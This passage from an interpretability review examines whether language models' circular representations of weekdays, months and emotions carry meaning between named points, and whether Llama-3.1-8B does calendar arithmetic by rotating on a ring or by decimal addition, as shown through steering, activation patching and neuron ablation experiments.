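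The reference circle is also an idealisation. *Investigating the structure of emotions by analyzing similarity and association* (Iwaki and Takahashi, 2026) collected similarity ratings for 48 emotion words and compared them with Plutchik's wheel, another circular arrangement of emotions. The ratings mostly agreed with the wheel, but surprise was closer to joy than to fear, the opposite of its position on the wheel. Training a model to match an ideal circle could therefore make it less like people for some emotions.

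The circular layout did have a practical advantage in that it kept its clustering performance when Yamauchi and Aizawa reduced mE5's embeddings to a few dimensions. It also did about as well as the others at separating only a few emotions, but did worse than them with many dimensions or many emotions.

The reason is a lack of space on the circle. Twelve evenly spaced emotions are 30 degrees apart, so the boundary between two neighbours is only 15 degrees from each. In a space with many dimensions, all twelve can be at least 90 degrees apart, which puts the boundaries at least 45 degrees away. The 171 emotions in Hollowell's list would be only 2.1 degrees apart on a circle.

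The two layouts are compatible, because a language model can arrange emotions roughly in a circle in one plane and separate neighbours along other dimensions. In Gemma 2 27B, 60% of the variance between emotions lies outside the plane of the first two components.

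## Whether the space between weekdays means anything

The tests so far compare the positions of named concepts, such as Monday or joy, but don't examine the points between them. A smooth curve can pass through any seven points, so drawing one around the ring of weekdays doesn't show that the points between the days mean anything. If a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday does mean something, it most likely represents either midnight or uncertainty about which of the two days it is.

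### Evidence for a continuous ring

Engels and colleagues raised this question about their own plots, in which the days clustered at the corners of a heptagon with nothing between neighbours. They gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", and plotted the layer-30 activations in the same plane as the day names alone. The early version of each day lay towards the day before and the late version towards the day after, as expected if position around the ring followed time continuously. But they only plotted activations, and didn't move one along the ring to test whether this changed the time the model represented.

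Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, did move activations along the ring. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and took the activation at layer 28 of 32 on the last token before the answer. They reduced the activations to 64 principal components, averaged the activations that shared a correct answer, and joined the seven averages with a periodic cubic spline, a smooth closed curve with one cubic piece between each pair of neighboring averages.

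To describe the model's behaviour, they recorded the probability it gave to each of the seven days, plus one figure for all other tokens. They compared two such lists, p and q, by their Hellinger distance:

d(p, q) = (1/√2) ‖√p − √q‖

The square root applies to each probability separately. The distance is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with no outcome in common. Suppose the model always gives 90% probability to its answer and 5% to each neighbouring day. The outputs for Monday and Tuesday are 0.76 apart, those for Monday and Wednesday 0.97, and those for Monday and Thursday 1. The outputs therefore form a ring as well, and its shape depends on the small probabilities the model gives to days other than its answer.

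Distances along the activation curve correlated at 0.99 with distances along a similar curve through the outputs. This is weak evidence about the space between weekdays, because the researchers ran the model only on ordinary questions and took every point between the days from the two fitted curves. Distances along any two closed curves with seven evenly spaced days in the same order would correlate almost perfectly, whatever the model does between the days.

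The steering experiment is better evidence. For every pair of days, Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the activation with each of 50 points along the curve and averaged the resulting outputs over 16 prompts. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, probability moved steadily through Tuesday and Wednesday. Along a straight line between the same two days, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours. Outputs along the curve also stayed closer to the curve of normal outputs, with a total deviation of 0.34, against 0.93 for the straight line. Part of that gap could be because the straight-line version replaced the whole activation, while the curved version replaced only the 64 components.

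Bhalla and colleagues also steered smoothly between weekday averages and concluded that the ring influences the model's behaviour. The ring can do so even if the points between weekdays mean nothing. With only four layers left, a blend of Monday and Tuesday reaches the output almost unchanged. Suppose Monday's score starts 4 points above Tuesday's and ends 4 points below it, changing at a constant rate. Considering only those two words, Monday's probability then goes from 98% to 88%, 50%, 12% and 2% at equal steps. The same smooth change would happen between "fork" and "knife". *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a summary by Goodfire, the interpretability company involved in the research, describes the data as seven clusters in a rough circle and the curve as a way to model them.

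### Steps at an early layer

If smoothness comes from being close to the output, it should disappear when researchers steer earlier in the model. Gupta and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with the same kind of spline. They used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", and changed the activation on the day's name at layer 2. If a is the original activation, c the average for the day in the sentence, and σ(u) the point at position u on the curve, the new activation is

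x = a + σ(u) − c

They moved around the ring in equal steps and recorded the effect at the sentence's final full stop. Both the output and the layer-28 activation changed little near each day and quickly in between, so a plot of the total change looks like a staircase. Steering at layer 28 gave a much smoother line. Using sentences matters because a question about weekdays pushes the model to choose one of seven names. The day names had only 2% of the probability at the full stop, compared with 74% where the model answers a weekday question.

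The staircase also appeared with the questions that Wurgaft and colleagues had used. In that comparison, the early and late interventions differ in both layer and target, because the early one acts on the day in the question and the late one acts on the answer. The early intervention can't steer the answer because the model hasn't worked it out by layer 2.

In an earlier experiment, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025, *Activation plateaus*) varied only the layer. They took pairs of texts that differed only in the last token and moved GPT-2 Large's activation gradually from one to the other. For some pairs, the output barely changed at first, then switched abruptly. The more layers there were between the intervention and the measurement, the flatter the plateaus and the sharper the switch. The plateaus vanished when the researchers froze the outputs of the MLPs, the parts of each layer that process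 tokens separately. Freezing attention, which moves information between tokens, had little effect. One would therefore expect the same seven points to produce a staircase at layer 2 and a smooth line at layer 28.

### Seven low points in sensitivity

Gupta and colleagues also measured how strongly the model reacts to a very small change at each point. They computed the Jacobian, a table of how much each entry of the layer-28 activation changes per unit change in each entry of the layer-2 activation. The square root of the sum of its squared entries combines the sensitivity in all directions into one number. Around the ring in Llama-3.1-8B, this number had seven minima, one at each day. The regions of low sensitivity also extended outward beyond the ring like the spokes of a wheel.

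Sensitivity is useful to measure because activations from real text seem to lie in regions where small changes hardly affect the output. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found such regions, separated by boundaries where small changes affect the output strongly. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that artificial activations, assembled from sparse autoencoder features, lack the plateaus of low sensitivity that surround real ones. High sensitivity between Monday and Tuesday would therefore suggest that the model doesn't normally have activations there.

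The size of the effect depends heavily on the direction of the change. These figures are the sensitivity between days divided by the sensitivity at the days:

| Direction of the small change | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random, at right angles to the weekday vectors | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
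| All directions combined | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The first row largely repeats the staircase result, since a quick change between days means high sensitivity along the ring. The other rows are a separate test of whether the models are less sensitive at the days in general, and they show a modest effect in two models and none in GPT-2 XL.

The weekday tokens in the output vocabulary explain part of the seven-fold pattern but not all of it. The vocabulary has tokens for Monday and Tuesday but none for anything in between, so the pattern could have come from those tokens alone. Gupta and colleagues tested this by removing the 14 weekday tokens from the output, counting each name with and without a leading space. The changes became much smaller, but seven peaks remained. The pattern also appeared in random sets of tokens, and it was strongest in tokens unrelated to weekdays.

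The objection that low sensitivity is an imperfect sign of a real state is harder to answer. Gupta and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows what causes plateaus, or whether they reliably mark the activations that occur in practice. They also acknowledge that the high sensitivity could be specific to the spline. Sensitivity might stay low along a different route from Monday to Tuesday that curves through other dimensions. I think the sensitivity results alone leave the question open, and the experiments that test possible meanings for the gaps are more informative.

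### Does the ring work like a clock?

If the ring represented time continuously, the 24 hours of a day would spread over the whole distance between neighbouring days, which is 44 to 60 degrees in Llama-3.1-8B. Gupta and colleagues measured the spread with their sentences combining clock times and days. The clock times shifted each day's position in the direction that Engels and colleagues had found, with early hours towards the previous day and late hours towards the next, but the largest shift was 6.3 degrees.

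Almost all of the variation between the average activations for different hours (99.8%) lay outside the weekday plane, and the main direction for time was at 88 degrees to it. Phrases with no connection to time, such as "very rainy", moved the days around the ring about as far as clock times did. A shift of a few degrees is therefore normal when the wording changes, but this doesn't explain why the clock-time shifts had a consistent direction. Perhaps Tuesday comes up more often in texts about late Monday night than in texts about Monday morning.

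The researchers then tested whether the model uses these small shifts. They gave it unfinished sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and calculated the average hour it predicted from the probabilities of 625 ways to write a time. If Wednesday's point stood for noon, moving halfway to Thursday should change the time by 12 hours. The move changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute.

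This null result could have meant that the intervention was too weak to change any prediction about time. To check, Gupta and colleagues took the average difference between activations for late and early times, removed the part that ran along the ring, and steered the same distance along what remained. The prediction moved 1.1 hours later or 1.8 hours earlier, depending on which way they steered. A random direction of the same length changed it by less than 0.03 hours. Llama therefore has a direction for the time of day, outside the weekday ring, that affects its predictions. This is the best evidence against the clock interpretation, although Engels and colleagues studied a different model, Mistral 7B, and nobody has reported the same steering test on that model.

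### Uncertainty between two days

The halfway point could instead represent uncertainty. When Wurgaft and colleagues steered an activation to a point between two neighbouring days, the model divided its probability between them, which fits this idea. But the experiment shows only how the last few layers respond to an activation that the researchers put there, not whether the model itself produces such an activation when it is uncertain between two days.

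Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", with five levels of preference between the two days, and read the activation at the final full stop. Activations for evenly balanced sentences stayed near the spoke of one day or the other and moved towards the centre. They would have landed in the gap between the days if uncertainty ran along the ring. For days two steps apart, the average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius, while the typical angle from the nearest spoke hardly changed. When a sentence favoured the other day, 76 to 95% of the activations lay along that day's spoke.

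Averaging the activations would have hidden this result. If half the activations for an evenly balanced sentence lie on Monday's spoke and half on Wednesday's, their average is near Tuesday, where there may be no activations. Gupta and colleagues therefore analysed the two groups separately.

The wording of the example is questionable, because a flight that leaves sometimes on Monday and sometimes on Tuesday involves no uncertainty about either departure. However, the pattern also held for five other sets of sentences, including some with "perhaps" and some with stated odds or percentages. A more serious limitation is that the groups separated clearly only for days two or three steps apart. The spokes for neighbouring days, such as Monday and Tuesday, are too close together, so the evidence is weakest for the gaps that a continuous ring would need to fill.

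Wurgaft and colleagues found something similar when they made Llama 3.1 70B less certain by asking it to add up to 20 days instead of a few. The averages for each number of days to add formed a circle, and the circles were stacked roughly like a cylinder. Steering around one of the first three circles still took the model through the days in order, and its answers were less certain on circles for larger numbers. In both experiments, then, overall uncertainty changes with movement off the ring rather than with movement around it.

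### Weekdays in ordinary text

The space between weekdays might represent time, uncertainty or something else. To look for other possibilities, Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 excerpts from FineWeb, a large collection of web text. Each was 16 tokens long and ended in the name of a day. They used about a third of the excerpts to find the weekday plane at layer 28, then plotted the rest on it.

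Activations for the same day had a typical scatter of 0.65 ring radii around their average, and neighbouring days are only 0.90 apart, so the gaps between days at first appeared full. But a point could lie between Monday and Tuesday either because the text moved Monday part of the way towards Tuesday or because it moved all seven days in the same direction. A text about business hours, for example, could cause the same shift whichever day it mentions.

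To tell these possibilities apart, the researchers replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and ran the model on all seven versions. They then subtracted the average of the seven activations from each one. This removes any shift the seven days share but would leave a rotation around the ring intact, because rotating a ring doesn't move its centre. The scatter fell to 0.23 ring radii, and the points formed seven separate clusters.

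If the seven versions had scattered independently, subtracting the average would have reduced the scatter only from 0.65 to about 0.60. It fell to 0.23, so roughly 87% of the squared scatter came from movement that all seven days shared. Even if all the remaining scatter ran along the ring, the typical shift would be about 13 degrees, half the distance to the midpoint between neighboring days.

The matched excerpts are good evidence that ordinary contexts don't usually turn Monday into something partway to Tuesday, but they can't rule out a rare context that does.

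### Concepts with real values in between

Weekdays are discrete. There is no day between Monday and Tuesday for a model to learn about, so finding seven separate states is less surprising than the ring's smooth appearance suggests. Gupta and colleagues make this point and leave continuous concepts such as colour for later work. Their result is a reason to test the gaps in other layouts, but it doesn't show that those gaps are also empty.

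The space between points may be meaningful for release dates. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) used 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020. Its method finds functions of the date that a linear probe can read from Llama 2-7b's activations, then finds the direction in which the model represents each function. Together, these directions trace a curve. Adding vectors that follow this curve to the activations shifted the years the model gave for famous works towards a chosen target. Works exist from every part of the period, so the points between two years correspond to real inputs. A stricter test of the gaps would leave out all works from 1980 to 1984, fit the curve to the rest, and check whether steering into the gap makes the model answer 1982.

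*The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (Savietto, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) is the closest existing test on colour. For each of 100 hues around the colour wheel, they computed an average vector from images in three models that accept both images and text. The vectors formed a continuous closed loop, although those for hues that people call green bunched together. When a model had to pick the colour most like a sample, the similarities between these vectors predicted its confidence better than distances on the colour wheel did (correlations of 0.78 to 0.84, against 0.60 to 0.66). But the steering experiments on colour used only six named colours, so they didn't test the hues in between.

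Colour may be harder to study in models trained only on text. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) compared the models' layouts of written colour descriptions with CIELAB, a colour space in which distances approximate the differences people see. The match was weak, with a centred kernel alignment of 0 to 0.2, and was best in the early to middle layers. A researcher would have to establish that there is a colour ring at the chosen layer before asking what the distances between its colours mean.

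One could show a model that accepts images a real blue-green and check that the activation falls between those for blue and green. One could then steer the activation for a blue image to the same point and see whether the model describes the image as blue-green. Measuring sensitivity around the colour ring would also help to interpret the weekday results. If sensitivity stayed low all the way round, the seven minima on the weekday ring would probably arise because days are discrete. If it rose between named colours, where real hues exist, high sensitivity would not be a sign of an empty region, and the minima would be much weaker evidence about weekdays.

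## Whether the model computes with the ring

If a model arranges the months in a ring, like the hours on a clock face, it could find the month six months after August by starting at August and moving halfway round to February. It could also count. August is month 8, so adding 6 gives 14, and subtracting 12 gives 2, which is February. Both methods give the right answer, and a plot of the months doesn't show which one the model uses.

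### Two routes to February

Here is the rotation, with each month taking up 30 degrees:

1. Put August, the eighth month, at 240 degrees.
2. Turn "six" into 180 degrees.
3. Add the angles to get 420 degrees, which is the same position as 60.
4. Read off the month at 60 degrees, February.

A network stores the sine and cosine of an angle rather than the angle itself, so adding two angles takes multiplication:

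cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

For August and six, this gives (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5, the cosine of 60 degrees.

Small networks trained only on this kind of arithmetic do arrange numbers in circles, but researchers disagree about what the networks do with them. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two algorithms that start from the same circle. The "clock" is the rotation above. The "pizza" averages the two points, so August and six give a point at 210 degrees, and doubling that angle gives 420 again. Averaging fails when the points are opposite each other. August plus two and March plus nine both average to the centre of the circle, although the answers are October and December. The pizza networks make up for this by using several circles at once. One of them got 32.8% of sums right with a single circle and 91.4% with three.

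Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, re-examined trained networks of both types and concluded that they all use the same algorithm. The first layer of neurons in the "clock" network had the filled disc that averaging produces. Whichever group is right, neither could answer the question from the circle of inputs alone, and both had to study what happened to it afterwards.

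The counting method turns August into 8, adds 6, and turns 14 into February, so it doesn't need a circle of months.

### Replacing the month on its own token

Engels and colleagues tested whether their circles affect a model's answers. They wrote 49 weekday prompts, such as "Two days from Monday is", and 144 month prompts, covering every starting point with every duration up to one full cycle. They counted an answer as correct if the right day or month scored highest among the valid options:

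| | Weekdays (of 49) | Months (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has both circles and can't do either task, so having a ring is not enough to calculate with it.

For the two larger models, the researchers took the activations on the starting day or month and reduced them to five principal components. They then fitted a linear map P from those components to a perfect circle, with the days or months evenly spaced. To change Monday to Thursday, they replaced the activation with

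x′ = x̄ + WᵀP⁺(c − PWx̄)

where x̄ is the average activation over all prompts, W holds the five component directions, P⁺ is the approximate inverse of P, and c is Thursday's position on the ideal circle. The new activation has Thursday's position in the plane and average values everywhere else. It uses nothing from a real prompt about Thursday except the label.

The researchers compared setting two coordinates with replacing all five components, replacing the whole activation, and replacing the activation with the average. They measured how far each edit moved the model's scores from the original answer towards the new one, and averaged the results over 294 weekday edits and 1,584 month edits. In early layers, setting two coordinates worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation, and usually better than replacing the five components.

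The effect also appeared with a plane that hadn't been fitted for the purpose. At layer 8 of Mistral, the plane that Engels and colleagues had found with a sparse autoencoder shifted the scores by 2.01, compared with 2.58 for the fitted plane. When they used both layer-8 planes at layer 6, the autoencoder's plane still shifted the scores by 2.32, while the fitted plane had almost no effect. They also tried points across the plane, from the centre out to twice the circle's radius, and the model's answer depended mostly on the angle.

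This is good evidence that the model reads the starting day from the circle. It doesn't show that the model rotates anything, because each edit changes only the starting day, and the rest of the network still computes the answer. Engels and colleagues suggested a clock or pizza algorithm based on a different result. At layer 25 of Mistral, on the last token of the prompt, they removed everything that depended on the starting day alone or the duration alone, and found a clear circle ordered by the answer. But a model that counted to the answer and then looked up the day could have the same circle.

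### Numbers on several rings

To test the counting method, one has to know how a model represents 8, 6 and 14. Language models turn out to put numbers on rings too, with periods that suit decimal digits. A Fourier feature with period T places the number n at an angle of 360n/T degrees, so numbers that differ by T share a position. Adding 8 and 6 on four such rings gives:

| Period | 8 | 6 | Sum | Numbers at that angle |
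|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0, 2, 4, … |
| 5 | 216° | 72° | 288° | 4, 9, 14, … |
| 10 | 288° | 216° | 144° | 4, 14, 24, … |
| 20 | 144° | 108° | 252° | 14, 34, 54, … |

The ring with period 10 gives the last digit, and longer periods separate 4 from 14. A single ring with period 100 could in principle give every number below 100 its own position, but 14 and 15 would be only 3.6 degrees apart. They are 36 degrees apart with period 10 and on opposite sides with period 2, so the short periods help separate neighbouring numbers.

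In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) fitted the activations for the numbers 0 to 99 with a straight line and circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. They found this structure in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They then gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number and replaced that number's activation with the one their formula predicts for the right number. This raised the right answer's score by 7.21 at the best layer, compared with 8.34 when they used the right number's real activation. Nine principal components raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial with as many terms as the formula raised it by 3.09. A version of the formula fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, which rules out the possibility that any sufficiently flexible curve would work. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024)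 reports a separate circle for each digit in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Moving a digit five places round its circle often changed the number as expected.

Finding these periods in a model is weak evidence of how it adds. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every model it examined, and even in a plain count of how often each number appears in text. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger period-10 signal than a transformer trained on the same text. Yet a linear classifier could read the last digit from the transformer's embeddings but did no better than chance on the LSTM's, because other variation obscured the signal.

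### The sum at layer 18

*Arithmetic in the Wild*, released in May 2026, applies these ideas to calendar and clock arithmetic. The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B answer questions about months, weekdays and 24-hour time, as well as ordinary sums of numbers up to 100. They asked where the model does the calculation, whether it does it the same way for all four tasks, and what the intermediate result looks like.

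To locate the calculation, they used distributed alignment search, which trains a small subspace (here at most 16 dimensions) to carry one piece of information. Suppose the subspace is meant to hold the starting month. Copying its contents from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer December, two months after October. The score is the share of held-out pairs for which this works. On the last token of the prompt, on either side of layer 18's MLP, the best subspaces scored:

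| | Start, before | Offset, before | Answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

After the MLP, the score for the starting month fell by about 80 points. The two inputs therefore enter this MLP separately, and the MLP begins to combine them.

The ring of months was present on the month's own token throughout the layers. On the last token, the researchers couldn't reliably find a ring of answers until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the answer could be copied from one prompt to another. I don't find this convincing by itself. They searched only the top five principal components, so they could have missed a ring at layer 18. Engels and colleagues had also seen no obvious ring of answers in the top components until they removed the variation due to the inputs.

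The stronger test moves the intermediate result between tasks. If layer 18 holds an ordinary sum, its contents during "6 + 8 =" should also work in a question about months. When the researchers copied them into such a question, the model tended to answer February, the 14th month counting from January. Across months, weekdays and hours, it gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time, and for months it did about as well as on an unmodified prompt.

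Copying in the other direction, from "six months after August" into an addition prompt, made the model answer 14. This worked for over 60% of month prompts, counting cases where the model added an unexplained 100 and answered 114. The model never answered with a month. The clearest evidence against rotation around the calendar is that two questions whose answer is March, one with a sum of 3 and the other with a sum of 15, produced different numbers in the addition prompt. Both sums are at the same point on a twelve-month ring, so a position on that ring couldn't explain the difference.

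The same test helps explain some of the model's mistakes. For 63% of the month questions that Llama answered wrongly, such as "twenty months after October", the copied state still gave the right sum (here 30). The model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the sum into a month.

### The rings and neurons that do the adding

The researchers trained linear probes on addition prompts to read the sine and cosine of the sum for each period. The probes worked well for periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. On the calendar tasks, the same probes also showed rings with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. The researchers then used the probes to steer the model. For "four months after March", where the sum is 7, setting the rings to 6 should produce June instead of July. Averaged over prompts, the model's answers followed the target for all four tasks.

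The steering needed rings ten times their normal size, and it mostly failed on some prompts, including "three months after January". A comparison with random changes of the same length would be useful for changes this large, but the steering results don't include one. Steering is therefore weaker evidence for the account than copying activations that the model itself produced.

The weekdays were also awkward because they have no agreed numbering. Copying weekday sums into addition suggested that Monday counts as 5, but steering worked best with Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. The researchers say they don't understand the numbering. The two results may be compatible, though, because steering weekdays used only periods 2, 5 and 10, on which numbers 10 apart look the same. If Monday is 5, the next Saturday to Friday are 10 to 16, which would look the same as 0 to 6 in the steering experiment.

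Finally, the researchers looked for neurons in layer 18's MLP that write into the subspace for the sum. They found 28, about 0.2% of the total, and measured accuracy without them and with only them:

| Task | Normal | Without the 28 | Only the 28 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |
| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |

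The calendar figures are for offsets of up to one cycle. Removing all the other neurons in the MLP did far less damage than removing these 28, so the damage is not just a result of disrupting the layer. Accuracy without the 28 is still well above chance, so other parts of the model must contribute.

Each neuron responds periodically to the sum and writes to the ring with the same period. Many of them also do the multiplication that rotation requires. A neuron in this kind of MLP multiplies two readings of the activation, and in 17 of the 28 neurons on the hours task, one reading mostly followed the starting hour and the other the offset. One neuron combines a signal for hours that are multiples of five with a signal for offsets such as six and eleven. Llama therefore seems to compute with the rings of decimal arithmetic rather than the ring of months. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* relates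 the sharing of one adding mechanism across several tasks to the model's finite number of parameters, since sharing uses fewer of them.

In a follow-up, *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) extended the month questions to offsets of up to 95, on which Llama-3.1-8B scored 36.3%. They trained a small set of added weights to bring the representations of the start and the offset at layer 18 closer to ideal rings with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20. Accuracy rose to 73.3% without any training on the answers, about the same as with ordinary training on the answers (71.9%). But when they copied only the sharpened ring coordinates into the original model, accuracy was 37.3%, and copying a random subspace of the same size did no better. They recovered most of the gain by copying the 16 directions that training had changed the most. Training towards these rings helps,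 but part of what it improves lies outside the planes that the probes identify.

### How both results can be true

Engels and colleagues edited the day or month on its own token, mostly in the first half of the model. The edits stopped working around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the starting day or month to the last token. The later work studied the last token at layer 18. If an edit changes August to September before the copying, the last token receives September, the sum becomes 15 instead of 14, and the model answers March. Rotation would also give March, so the early edit can't show whether the model adds or rotates.

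Haim and McNamee found the same handover in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Changing the starting month or the interval at its own token had most of its effect in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, while changing the last token towards another answer did so in the last third. Weekday and clock questions showed the same pattern. The layer-28 steering in the previous section belongs to this later stage.

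A model's mistakes alone are weak evidence of which method it uses. Rotation should make "four months after November" no harder than "four months after January", whereas counting adds a conversion step when the sum passes 12. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Llama-3.1-8B answered every month question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, and 55% of the rest. Offsets above twelve, which always pass the end of the year, widen the gap. For sums above 12 with an offset of at most twelve, I calculate an accuracy of about 67% from the reported totals. The gap is much smaller with the prompts of Engels and colleagues. Llama 3 8B made one mistake in 144 questions, and Mistral got 60 of 66 right when the sum stayed within the year and 65 of 78 when it didn't. The studies used different prompts and scoring, so the size of the gap may depend more on those differences than on the algorithm.

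### How to test whether a model uses a shape

These experiments suggest a procedure that would work for other shapes as well.

1. **Change only the position on the shape.** Choose a token and a layer, move the activation to another concept's position and see whether the output changes as predicted. Replacing the whole activation shows how large the effect could be.
2. **Compare with changes of the same size.** Random directions show whether any disturbance would do. They are an easy baseline to beat, because nearly all of a random direction lies outside the plane of the ring. Random directions among the concept vectors themselves, or a ring fitted to the months in scrambled order, are harder tests.
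3. **Find a case where another algorithm predicts something different.** Without one, a successful edit shows only that the model reads the shape.

For "six months after August", the two algorithms predict:

| Experiment | Rotation around the months | Decimal addition |
|---|---|---|
| Change August to September on its token | March | March |
| Copy the result into an addition prompt | no way to tell 2 from 14 | 14 |
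| Copy the result of "6 + 8 =" into the question | no reason to expect February | February |
| Remove the neurons that add numbers | little effect | frequent errors |

The first row describes the kind of experiment Engels and colleagues ran, and the other three come from the later study. It also helps to edit the operation separately from what it acts on. *Artificial Unintelligence?* (2026) found that an activation copied from one circular task repaired another much better when it carried a compatible operation. A copied activation could keep the ring intact but supply the wrong operation, so a failed edit doesn't necessarily mean that the model doesn't use the ring.

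Nobody has run the full set of tests on a second model. Mistral and Qwen show the same handover between tokens, and GPT-J and Pythia have similar number rings, but this doesn't show that any of them answers calendar questions by decimal addition. Even in Llama-3.1-8B, the evidence covers only months, weekdays and hours, and only questions that count forwards. Llama might use a different method for questions like "four months before July" or "how many months from July to September", and for cycles without a familiar numbering, such as the seasons or the points of the compass. How Llama turns 14 into February is also unknown.
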